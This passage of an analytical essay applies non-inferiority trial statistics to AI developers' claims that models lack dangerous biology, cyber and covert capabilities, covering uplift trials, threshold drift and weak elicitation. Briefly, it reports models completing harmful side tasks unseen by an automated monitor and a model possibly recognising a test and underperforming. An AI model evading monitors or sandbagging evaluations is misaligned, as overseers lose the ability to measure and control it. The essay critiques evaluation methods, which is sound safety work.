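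In a planning exercise, five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two teams had experts in plant disease and three did not. The graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best team without such an expert outscored one of the expert teams on every measure. Anthropic and its partner, Frontier Design Group, concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. But with only five teams, the exercise could have missed a real difference, as a small drug trial can. Here, that error would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

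Outside partners helped design and grade several of these tests, but Anthropic made the final determination. Public safety did not depend entirely on the finding, because Anthropic also restricted access to biology research capabilities with both legitimate and harmful uses, as it had for the earlier Mythos 5.

A threshold stated in words can be changed, just as a number can. The February policy described a model that could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to produce weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes like COVID-19. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an update to this threshold since the previous report. The September definition requires the model to substitute for scarce experts. In between, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than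 for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors.

The change of wording may not have altered the result, because whether Mythos 5 would have met the February definition depends on how destructive the resulting weapons could be. But a reader can immediately see that a margin has moved from 5% to 10%, and would find it much harder to judge how much more capable a model must be to replace an expert than to help one significantly.

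### Treating a model as capable when absence is unproven

Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by assuming that a model has the capability when they are unsure. Anthropic finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 meets the CB-1 definition, and treats the model as though it does. When it launched Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for general use, Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries because of dual-use concerns.

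OpenAI has taken a similar approach. Its Preparedness Framework defines High and Critical levels of capability for several kinds of risk. In 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could operate a web browser and run code, as High for biology and chemistry, and activated the corresponding safeguards without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. More recently, after assessing earlier models as High for cyberattacks, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". The GPT-6 Astra system card (OpenAI, 2026) describes the model as OpenAI's first to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks and the most capable it has broadly deployed.

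Like a non-inferiority test, this policy requires evidence that the capability is absent. If the evidence is inconclusive, the developer assumes that the capability is present. The developer still needs a standard for deciding when it has ruled the capability out. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Neither condition specifies a number of systems or a success rate, so two careful evaluators could disagree about the same model.

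Assuming the worst about a model works well when the developer has effective safeguards and can accept their drawbacks. Anthropic notes that it may then spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold, which is reasonable because the answer would not change what it does. But safeguards also block legitimate work, and the broadest ones obstruct biologists. Developers therefore still rely on findings that a capability is absent when they decide which models can have lighter restrictions, and they often reach those findings by comparing a model with an earlier one.

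### When the last model becomes the standard

Anthropic often compares a new model with one it has already assessed. In May 2026, its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 reported that the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond Mythos Preview. The *System Card* for Sonnet 5 made a similar statement in June about Opus-class and Mythos-class models. In July, the *System Card* for Opus 5 stated that the model was "not more capable overall" than Fable 5.

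The September releases continued the pattern. Anthropic found modest gains in Mythos 5.1 over Mythos 5 and Opus 5, but no significant improvement in the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5 below CB-2. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the model "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of its disqualifying weaknesses.

In summaries on its website, Anthropic (2026) makes the inference explicit for smaller models. It says that Opus 5.5 does not reach the higher thresholds and that Sonnet 5.5 is not more capable, so Sonnet 5.5 does not reach them either. It reasons the same way about Haiku 5.5, whose ability to develop new weapons it estimates to be well below that of three models that have not met CB-2. Because Haiku 5.5 was not at the frontier, Anthropic gave it only automated tests for these risks, with no human experts or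 participants. As a result of these comparisons, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have narrower biology safeguards than Opus 5.5.

Such comparisons save effort, and they are sound if the earlier model was safe and the new one is no better at anything that matters. But a model can be better than another at some tasks and worse at others. Haiku 5.5 outperformed both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, although it struggled to use those predictions to design new ones. Rankings can also depend on the testing software. On a virology test, Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Opus 5 scored 0.55 with the current software. With the previous version, they scored 0.56 and 0.59 respectively. Anthropic does not consider these differences between versions meaningful, which implies that a gap of 0.04 between two models on this test is not strong evidence that one is more capable.

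"No more capable than the last model" is a non-inferiority claim with the earlier model as the comparator, but Anthropic states no margin for its comparisons. Without one, "differed only modestly" could describe an increase of 2% or 30%.

Small increases can accumulate, much as successive drugs can lose an original treatment's benefit. Suppose that the first model completes 5% of the tasks in a dangerous family, that the hazard threshold corresponds to 7.5%, and that each new release may exceed the last by a tenth. After five releases, the success rate could be

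5% × 1.1^5 = 8.05%

The fifth release is 61% above the first and has crossed the hazard threshold, although each release was within the permitted margin of the one before it.

The problem is worse if evaluators look only for a statistically significant difference. If the first model completes 20% of tasks and each of five later releases adds 4 percentage points, the last completes 40%. With 200 separate tasks for each model, comparing neighbouring releases would miss the improvement about six times in seven, while comparing the last release with the first would detect the total improvement more than 99% of the time.

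Even a single strict comparison requires a lot of data. To show that a model with a 20% success rate is less than 2 points better than its predecessor, evaluators would need about 8,400 tasks per model to have a 90% chance of showing this if the two are equally capable. They would need fewer if both models attempted the same tasks, since some of the variation would cancel out. Few evaluations of dangerous capabilities are close to this large, so most cannot support a claim that two models' success rates are within a tenth of each other.

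Anthropic has some protection against drift because it does not rely on comparison alone. It also ran a full set of expert exercises on Mythos 5.1 and looked directly for the weaknesses that mattered. It has also been willing to revise an inherited conclusion. In August it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (models that act in ways the company did not intend) from very low to low because of new information about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests.

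But the November release shows how quickly a measured capability can rise while the conclusion stays the same. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the newest system card, quotes results from another 16-hour planning exercise. Graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, a 79% increase between models released about seven weeks apart. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still showed poor judgement about which ideas were new, so the finding that it remained below CB-2 may well be correct. Mowshowitz agrees with the finding but asks what higher number would have changed it.

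Evaluators could limit drift by measuring every later model against a fixed comparator, such as the last model for which they had direct evidence of safety. This would prevent a developer from treating each modest improvement as the starting point for the next. Once a new model exceeded the comparator by more than the margin, evaluators would need new direct evidence. They could still make inferences like the one about Haiku 5.5, if the smaller model was no better at any of the relevant skills.

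### Comparing a model with its competitors

A developer can also argue that its model adds little to the danger because other companies' models are already available. Anthropic's policy calls this "marginal risk analysis", an argument that the company's own risks are relatively lower given those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, withholding one model may not protect anyone. Anthropic adds that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would determine the pace of development.

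Low marginal risk may be a good reason to release a model, but it is not evidence that the model lacks a capability. Two equally dangerous models each have a marginal risk close to zero when the other is available. Judging models by marginal risk also allows capability to drift upward across companies. If two developers take turns releasing models 10% more capable than the other's latest, each can truthfully say that it added only a little, but the fifth release is 61% above the starting point.

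The size of the margin matters here too, and the developer benefits from making the increase look small. Williams and Freund raise this concern about the old policy, which let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors did not have equivalent ones. If Anthropic had kept its promise to pause and then used this exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that the marginal increase in risk was small even when it was not.

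Version 3.0 includes some protection against this. Anthropic must report when it considers a model's risk significant in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from the whole industry. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the risk report needs approval from both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. Anthropic must also describe what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards. These rules separate the question of what the model can do from whether to release it anyway, but they set no limit on the marginal increase in risk.

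### What outside reviewers can check

Anthropic has invited outsiders to examine its reasoning, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of its risk reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, which Anthropic also applied to future models within a specified scope. METR (2026) later reviewed an argument about the risk that models could automate research and development. That argument covered Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model". METR issued an updated review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

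Stating the scope in advance is useful because it limits the later models to which a conclusion can be applied. Limiting the scope to less capable models is safer than including slightly better ones, but someone still has to decide which capabilities to compare.

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's more recent claim that the risk from misaligned models was low, and agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Anthropic's *Risk Report* gives several other grounds, including evidence about the models' alignment and the chance that monitoring would prevent harm. If limited capability is the main reason to judge the risk low, the overall judgement depends on another claim that a capability is absent, and a more capable model could undermine it even if nothing else changed.

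The report's first claim is that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", which roughly means the ability to act against their developers' wishes without detection. Some of these abilities can be measured. Anthropic has tested whether models can complete a harmful side task while an automated monitor watches them. On one such test, with the model's reasoning hidden from the monitor, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time and Opus 5.5 49%. Anthropic still considered the risk from Opus 5.5 low. The result does not refute that judgement, since success in a test falls far short of causing a catastrophe, but a reader would want to know what success rate would refute it.

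Anthropic does use a number for one of its thresholds, but its overall judgement about whether its models meet that threshold is disputed. The threshold, for automated AI research, is met if the models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if they dramatically accelerate progress. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. It did not observe one with Mythos 5.1, and it reached the same overall conclusion about Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz objects to that conclusion, citing a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and potentially by up to 3 times.

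METR's best estimate is below 2, but its range extends well above 2. If the estimate measures the same thing as Anthropic's criterion, it does not establish whether the model crossed the threshold. An evaluator who treated a factor of 2 as a non-inferiority margin would have to report that the evidence had not excluded a dangerous acceleration, whatever their overall impression of the model.

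## What published trials of AI assistance rule out

In a few trials, investigators have given an AI model to one group of people but not another and compared how well the groups did at weapons-related tasks. In *Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute compared seven leading AI developers and credited only Anthropic with such a trial. None of the investigators discussed below planned a non-inferiority test, but if they reported a confidence interval, readers can compare its upper bound with a margin set independently of the results.

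Two margins are useful here. One is a doubling of people's success, a round number that makes trials easy to compare. The other is 2.8-fold, the highest uplift that Anthropic said in May 2025 would keep risk acceptable. Anthropic published that figure before the largest laboratory trial began, so nobody could have chosen it to fit its results. Whether either margin is low enough to protect the public depends on the hazard threshold.

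### The first null results

In early 2024, OpenAI and the American research institute RAND published the first controlled studies of whether AI helps people plan biological attacks. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to use either the internet alone or the internet plus a language model from the summer of 2023. The viability of their plans did not differ significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.64), according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI tested 50 biology experts and 50 students, giving GPT-4 to half of each group. It also found no significant difference, although average accuracy on a ten-point scale was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students.

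Both studies were too small for a null result to be very informative. RAND had four to six teams in each condition, and OpenAI had 25 people in each. With 25 people per group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions. With five teams per group, the effect has to be about two standard deviations for the study to have the same chance of detecting it.

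Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, criticise such designs as under-powered. They want investigators who find no significant difference to follow up with an equivalence test against limits set in advance. Their review lists nine trials. For four of them, two from Meta and two from Anthropic, the published result was that the difference was not significant, with no figure for its size, so nobody can compare those results with any margin.

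RAND's researchers advised monitoring later models. Anthropic quoted that advice in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) and reported that people with its Claude 4 models wrote much better plans than people with only the internet. Even a large study in 2023 could not have ruled out this effect, because the models available then were much weaker.

### The largest laboratory trial

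*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial of 153 novices that CSIS cites. The participants, who had almost no laboratory experience, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks resembled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence but used only low-risk materials. The investigators assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

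The main outcome of this superiority trial was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio, the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62, p = 0.759). Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex laboratory procedures.

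The data support that conclusion if "substantial" means at least a 2.8-fold increase, but the interval doesn't exclude a doubling. A non-inferiority test with a twofold margin gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the trial would fail the test at both the 2.5% and 5% levels.

The result against the 2.8-fold margin is also fragile. With only nine successes in total, the upper bound depends on the method used to calculate it. Hong and colleagues used a score method, which suits small counts. The simpler textbook formula for a risk ratio gives an upper bound of 2.83, just above the margin. If one more person with AI had succeeded, the score method would have given an upper bound of about 3.1.

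Whether the trial passes also depends on whether the margin is set as a difference or a ratio. The difference between the groups was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from roughly −10 to +7, so the trial would have passed with a margin of 10 points. From the 6.6% success rate without AI, an increase of 10 points is a 2.5-fold increase, which the interval for the ratio does not exclude. Both results can hold because the 6.6% is uncertain. If the true success rate without AI were 3%, the rate with AI could be 2.5 times as high and still be below 8%. An investigator who has not chosen between a difference and a ratio in advance can pick whichever gives the more reassuring result.

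The trial was less informative than its investigators had intended because the tasks were harder than they expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and had recruited enough people for a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the 6.6% success rate observed in the internet group, the trial had 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which would have raised the success rate to about 12.4%. A superiority test would therefore have missed a near doubling almost two times in three. For an odds ratio of 3, the power was 73%.

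### Signs of a smaller effect

Other results from the same trial suggest that AI did help somewhat. People with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and a larger share of them reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the investigators tracked. The clearest difference was in growing human cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059). People with AI also finished that task about six days sooner.

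The difference was larger among people who attended at least 35 sessions, with 79.7% succeeding at the cell task with AI and 62.5% without it (p = 0.025). The main analysis counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures. Including them makes the groups look more alike, as does including patients who stop taking their medicine in a drug trial. Investigators who want to show that uplift is below a margin should therefore report both analyses.

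Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participant skill. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability of any positive effect was 85.5%. The upper limit happens to equal the one for the main outcome, which was calculated differently.

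If the posterior distribution is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, these figures imply a 13% probability that the effect is more than a doubling and about a 40% chance that it is more than 1.5-fold. This might be fairly reassuring to someone who would accept a doubling, but it should not reassure someone worried about a 50% increase. The investigators chose the analysis after seeing how few people had completed the core tasks, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test. It also extrapolates from only five tasks.

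Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, describes the result more carefully in its public summary. It estimates that the average novice's uplift across the core tasks lies between 0.69-fold and 2.4-fold, and says this gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". It adds that measuring the effect precisely would require a larger sample.

### How many people a planned test would need

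The number of people needed depends mainly on how often people succeed without AI. Suppose that the model has no effect and the investigators want a 90% chance of showing this with a one-sided test at the 2.5% level. If p is the success rate in both groups and R is the margin as a ratio, the number of people in each group is approximately

n = 10.5 × 2(1 − p) / (p × (ln R)²)

where 10.5 is the square of 1.96 + 1.28, the normal cut-offs for the significance level and the power.

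| Success rate without AI | Margin of 1.5-fold | Margin of 2-fold | Margin of 2.8-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% (observed) | 1,810 | 620 | 280 |
| 12% (forecast) | 940 | 320 | 145 |
| 18.8% (planned) | 550 | 190 | 85 |
| 30% | 300 | 100 | 45 |

To exclude a doubling at the observed success rate, the trial would have needed about 620 people in each group, eight times as many as it had. If everyone worked the full 156 hours, that would take nearly 200,000 hours of laboratory time. Even at the planned success rate, 75 people per group would have been too few to exclude a doubling. If the model gave no help, the trial with its actual group sizes had roughly a 20% chance of excluding a doubling and a 40% chance of excluding a 2.8-fold increase.

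The required sample size grows quickly if the model helps a little. If its true effect is the pooled estimate of 1.42-fold, investigators would need about 2,100 people in each group to show that the effect is less than a doubling. A trial that large may be impractical for a developer whose model gives only modest help.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot and takes the more pessimistic view that laboratory studies will most likely be too small to have adequate statistical power. It concludes that evaluators cannot rely on traditional statistical significance and must combine numerical results with qualitative observations. Using qualitative observations is reasonable, because a study of ten people can show how AI helps or misleads someone even if it cannot measure how often. But having few participants does not make the effect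 smaller. If the upper confidence bound on the effect is above the margin, the qualitative evidence must be strong enough to justify a claim of safety by itself.

Investigators can recruit fewer people by choosing an outcome that more of them achieve, such as reaching an intermediate step. At a 30% success rate, a twofold margin requires about 100 people per group. But reaching an intermediate step may be a weaker predictor of who could finish the whole task. An outcome can also be so easy that the margin is meaningless. In the cell task, 55.3% succeeded without AI, so AI could have raised the rate by a factor of 1.81 at most. A trial with a twofold margin would have passed even if everyone with AI had succeeded.

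Anthropic had a similar problem in a 2024 pilot with eight people. It saw no evidence of uplift on basic laboratory tasks, but the people without AI did surprisingly well on all of them. That left little room for improvement, so Anthropic was right to report that the pilot was not strong evidence either way.

A wider margin also reduces the number of participants a trial needs, although the resulting claim is weaker. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend planning for the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and give fivefold uplift as an example. At a 6.6% success rate, investigators would need only about 115 people per group to exclude an effect of that size. But a model could then pass even if it tripled the number of novices who succeed, an effect few people would call negligible.

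### Much larger effects on computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with models of about the same age. Participants answered difficult biology questions or completed design and programming tasks, and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Some used only the internet, while others could also use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from partway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

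Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The whole interval is above 2, which is strong evidence that AI more than doubled accuracy on these tasks. But the interval includes 2.8, so the data don't settle whether the effect is above or below a 2.8-fold margin. Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores.

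The interval happens to begin very close to 2.62, where the interval for the laboratory trial's main outcome ends. Differences between the models are unlikely to explain much of the gap, since participants in both studies had access to models from the same three companies and the same few months. But the tasks were very different. Zhang and colleagues tested whether people could find and apply information, while the laboratory participants also had to handle equipment and keep cells alive. The laboratory participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

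The 4.16 figure comes from a small sample. Ten people without scientific backgrounds completed the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between working with AI and without it, and another 47 with programming experience did the longer tasks. A few participants found some of the questions online. These problems could shift the estimate considerably, but they would have to be severe to bring it down to 1.

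A developer could use the laboratory result to claim that the models of mid-2025 gave novice users at that time less than 2.8-fold uplift at completing this set of laboratory tasks. The result does not support the broader claim that the developer's model gives novices little help with biology in general. The laboratory claim is the more relevant one if an attacker's main obstacle is practical skill rather than knowledge.

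### Anthropic's 2.8-fold and 5-fold thresholds

Of these trials, the one in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 comes closest to testing against a margin. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric.

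Anthropic stated that an uplift of 2.8-fold or less would keep risk at acceptable levels and that an uplift of 5-fold or more would create significant additional risk. People without a model scored 25% ± 13%, those with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, and those with Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%. The uplift was therefore about 2.5-fold for Opus 4 and 1.7-fold for Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not require its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, but that Opus 4 was close enough to the 2.8-fold threshold that Anthropic could not rule out the need for them.

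Both estimates are below 2.8, but a non-inferiority test requires the upper bound of each confidence interval to be below 2.8 too. Anthropic does not give an interval for the ratios or say what "±" means. It could be half the width of a 95% confidence interval or the standard deviation, which describes how much individual scores varied. The intervals below are calculated from the published scores, assuming nine people per group and a roughly normal distribution for the logarithm of the ratio.

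| Model | Observed uplift | 95% interval if "±" is a 95% half-width | 95% interval if "±" is a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7 | 0.9 to 3.0 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.5 | 1.4 to 4.4 | 1.7 to 3.6 |

Opus 4 fails the test on either reading, which is consistent with Anthropic's decision to apply the safeguards. Sonnet 4 fails on the first reading and passes on the second, so the statistical support for giving it lighter safeguards depends on the meaning of "±", which is undefined. If "±" were a standard error, Sonnet 4's upper bound would be above 5. Stricter methods for groups this small would raise all the bounds somewhat.

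Vaccaro and colleagues list the uplift from Sonnet 4 as not significant. That fits the first reading, on which the interval includes 1, but not the second. But they may have inferred this from the same published scores, so their listing does not settle what Anthropic meant.

If Sonnet 4's true uplift was 1.7-fold, a modestly larger trial, with between 14 and 32 people per group depending on the reading, would have had a 90% chance of excluding a 2.8-fold uplift. Trials like this need far fewer people than the laboratory trial because everyone who writes a plan gets a score, whereas only nine of 153 novices completed the core laboratory tasks. If Opus 4's true uplift was 2.5-fold, the same chance of excluding 2.8-fold would have required about 300 people per group, even on the more favourable reading.

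The upper threshold, a fivefold uplift that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk, may have been impossible to reach. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, point out that five times a score of 25% is 125%. If the rubric stops at 100%, the largest possible uplift was fourfold. Anthropic also gave an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, without defining the term. Ho and Berg suggest that it may be the gain divided by the assisted score, which would make it equivalent to a fivefold ratio. If it is the difference between the two scores, people with the model would have needed 105%.

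A ratio depends heavily on the comparison group's score. If the people without a model had scored 35% instead of 25%, the same plans from the Opus 4 group would have meant an uplift of 1.8-fold. The ratio also depends on the rubric. Vaccaro and colleagues list an uplift of 2.1-fold for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, taken from that model's system card. Under Deloitte's updated rubric, it was 1.53-fold, according to Anthropic. That change is about half the distance between 1.7 and 2.8, so investigators need to fix the rubric along with the margin.

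Anthropic also set thresholds for the models' scores when working alone on two long virology tasks. A score below 50% would rule out the capability level that required ASL-3 safeguards, a score above 80% would count as evidence for it, and a score in between would require more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% on the first task and 72% on the second, and Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%.

Sonnet 4 was therefore above the rule-out threshold on both tasks. Anthropic still counted the result in its favour because it "remains below our rule-in threshold". This reverses the burden of proof set by the 50% threshold, since a score of 55% leaves open whether the model has the capability. Anthropic had other evidence, including expert testers who found Sonnet 4 much less helpful than Opus 4, and its decision may have been correct. But the virology tasks did not rule out the capability by Anthropic's own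 criterion, and the planning trial ruled it out on only one reading of the figures.

### Later trials with the same difficulty

In one of Anthropic's later trials with newer models, people tried to work out how to reconstruct a virus. According to the review by Vaccaro and colleagues, the uplift was 1.32-fold with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82-fold with Opus 4 and 1.97-fold with Opus 4.5. All three figures are below 2.8, but Vaccaro and colleagues found no published sample size. Without that or an interval, nobody outside the company can tell whether the data exclude a 2.8-fold uplift.

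More capable models have not always produced better results. In a virology trial, people using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, those using the newer Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, and those using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes measured uplift across the whole process of making a weapon as low, uncertain and "non-monotonic". It suggests that Opus 4.6 may have recognised the test and underperformed, in which case the test may not have detected the model's full ability.

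Chance is a simpler explanation. Suppose one model truly improves people's scores 1.8-fold and its successor improves them 2-fold, and each trial is as precise as the Sonnet 4 trial on the more favourable reading. The successor would then appear worse about a third of the time. A drop in measured uplift from one small trial to the next is therefore weak evidence that the newer model is less helpful.

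Amazon's trial, which Gupta and colleagues published in July 2026, was much larger and had a numerical criterion set in advance. Amazon's safety framework restricts models that give "material uplift" to people who want to make a weapon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had criticised the framework for not defining how much uplift is material. In the new trial, uplift is material if it improves the score by at least 10% of its range, or one point on a scale from 0 to 10.

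In the trial, 527 non-experts wrote plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. One group planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. The other two groups took part only on the first day, one with the model and one without it. Gupta and colleagues could therefore measure how much the model helped people write a plan and how much it helped them improve one. Technical and security experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model.

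An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and at least 10% of the range. The same measure had to meet both conditions for new plans and for revised ones. Gupta and colleagues report material uplift for the radiological plans but not for the chemical, biological or nuclear plans, although the model's effect on the practical side of revised chemical plans came close to the threshold.

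Amazon's test requires strong evidence of a material effect, so its 10% figure does not serve as a non-inferiority margin, which would require the data to exclude an effect that large. Suppose the model's true effect on some measure is exactly 10% of the range, for both new and revised plans. In each comparison, the observed effect will fall below 10% about half the time, however many people take part. If the two comparisons are independent, Amazon's test will fail to find material uplift on that measure at least three times in four. A non-inferiority test at the 2.5% level would clear the model one time in forty.

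Every condition that Amazon added made a false alarm less likely but raised the chance of missing a real danger. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections such as Bonferroni's can hide real risks in this way when the effect under study is a hazard. Grading many measures provides more chances to catch a dangerous model, but it does not put a stated limit on the probability of missing one.

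The same weakness affects the retest. After finding radiological uplift, Amazon trained the model to resist radiological requests and updated its content filters. Follow-up tests showed that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is good evidence that the measures helped if the effect fell sharply, but a fall from just above 10% to just below could be chance. Only an upper bound on the effect would distinguish the two cases.

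The trial may have been large enough to exclude an effect of 10%. In biology, 49 people wrote plans with the model from the start and 90 wrote their first plans without it. If the standard deviation of the scores was about 20% of the range, groups of that size would have had roughly an 80% chance of excluding a 10% effect when the model had no effect. Amazon could calculate the upper bound for each measure from the existing scores, without recruiting anyone else, and report which bounds are below 10%.

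## Whether the test could have detected the capability

The earlier calculations assume that the study gave a dangerous model a fair chance to succeed. A capable model may fail as often as one that lacks the capability if evaluators give it too little time or leave out a basic tool. Both models will then pass a test against a fixed margin. Clinical statisticians face the same problem when they try to show that two treatments are similar.

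### Assay sensitivity in clinical trials

Assay sensitivity is a trial's ability to detect a difference between treatments if one exists. Without it, treatments look more alike than they are. The European Medicines Agency points out in its draft guideline that this makes a false claim more likely in a non-inferiority trial, but not in a superiority trial, where the company has to show a difference.

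Suppose an old drug cures 70% of the patients who take it and a new one cures 60%. With a margin of 10 percentage points, a well-run trial would pass the new drug 2.5% of the time. But suppose 40% of the patients in each group stop taking their medicine, and 40% of those who stop recover anyway. The cure rates become 58% and 52%, so the difference shrinks to 6 points. With 2,000 patients in each group, the trial would pass the new drug about 72% of the time, and a larger trial would pass it more often.

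The agency warns that such faults can cause bias even when they favour neither group, and that the size of the bias is usually unknown. Statistical analysis cannot compensate for a badly run trial. If there is serious doubt about assay sensitivity, the result may be impossible to interpret.

The best check is a three-arm trial, in which investigators randomly assign patients to the new drug, the established drug or a placebo. The established drug should beat the placebo by about as much as it did in earlier trials. If it doesn't, the trial may also have been unable to detect whether the new drug was worse than the established one. A placebo group may be justifiable when the disease is short-lived or progresses slowly.

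When a trial has no placebo group, the agency expects companies to compare it with earlier trials on the established drug's results, the types of patients, the missing data and the departures from the protocol. This comparison is weaker evidence because it depends on the constancy assumption. If assay sensitivity is doubtful from the start, the agency advises against running a non-inferiority trial without a placebo group.

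### How weak elicitation hides a capability

Poor elicitation has the same effect on an AI evaluation as poor conduct has on a non-inferiority trial. Suppose a model can complete 20% of the tasks in a dangerous family when a skilled user gives it good tools and enough time. Evaluators with a margin of 5% use a weaker set-up, in which the model completes 2%. Six successes, the expected number in 300 trials, would give a p-value of 0.007 and an upper confidence bound of 3.9%. The evaluators would conclude that the capability is absent, although the model's success rate with the better set-up is four times the margin.

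More trials would make the error worse. With 60 successes in 3,000 trials, the upper bound falls to about 2.5%, even further from 20%. The evaluators would wrongly pass this model about 85% of the time with 300 trials and almost always with 3,000. The 5% limit on false reassurance covers only the success rate under the tested conditions.

A fixed margin gives a developer a reason to run enough trials, but no reason to search hard for the prompts and tools that bring out the skill being tested. A developer will do that search to advertise a useful skill, but it benefits from stopping early when it wants to show that a dangerous skill is absent.

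Some elicitation failures are easy to fix once someone notices them. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) cites refusals, CAPTCHAs and infrastructure failures as examples, which a person can resolve by hand in a small study. When METR (2026) compared different software for running models, it found its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. Evaluators can find such faults by reading the records of failed runs, but these may not reveal a better method that nobody has thought of.

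### The argument that tests give only lower bounds

If a model completes a task, evaluators know that it can do at least that much. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that failures never establish an upper bound on what a model can do. Their main reason is that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out a model's best performance. Further training or better tools could always turn a failure into a success.

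In the cybersecurity benchmark CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common type of software flaw. Researchers on Project Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. It exploited 71% of the vulnerabilities in one attempt and all of them in several. With a margin of 10% and enough trials, evaluators using the first set-up would have confidently concluded that the model lacked the capability, even though it could exploit every vulnerability in the set.

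Testing component skills does not remove the problem. Barnett and Thiergart point out that models can learn from material they read while working, so a model that narrowly fails at each component might acquire what it lacks during a real task. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls it "a commonplace" that tests give only a lower bound on capability. It adds that the conclusion also depends on the grader, who can certify only the differences they can distinguish.

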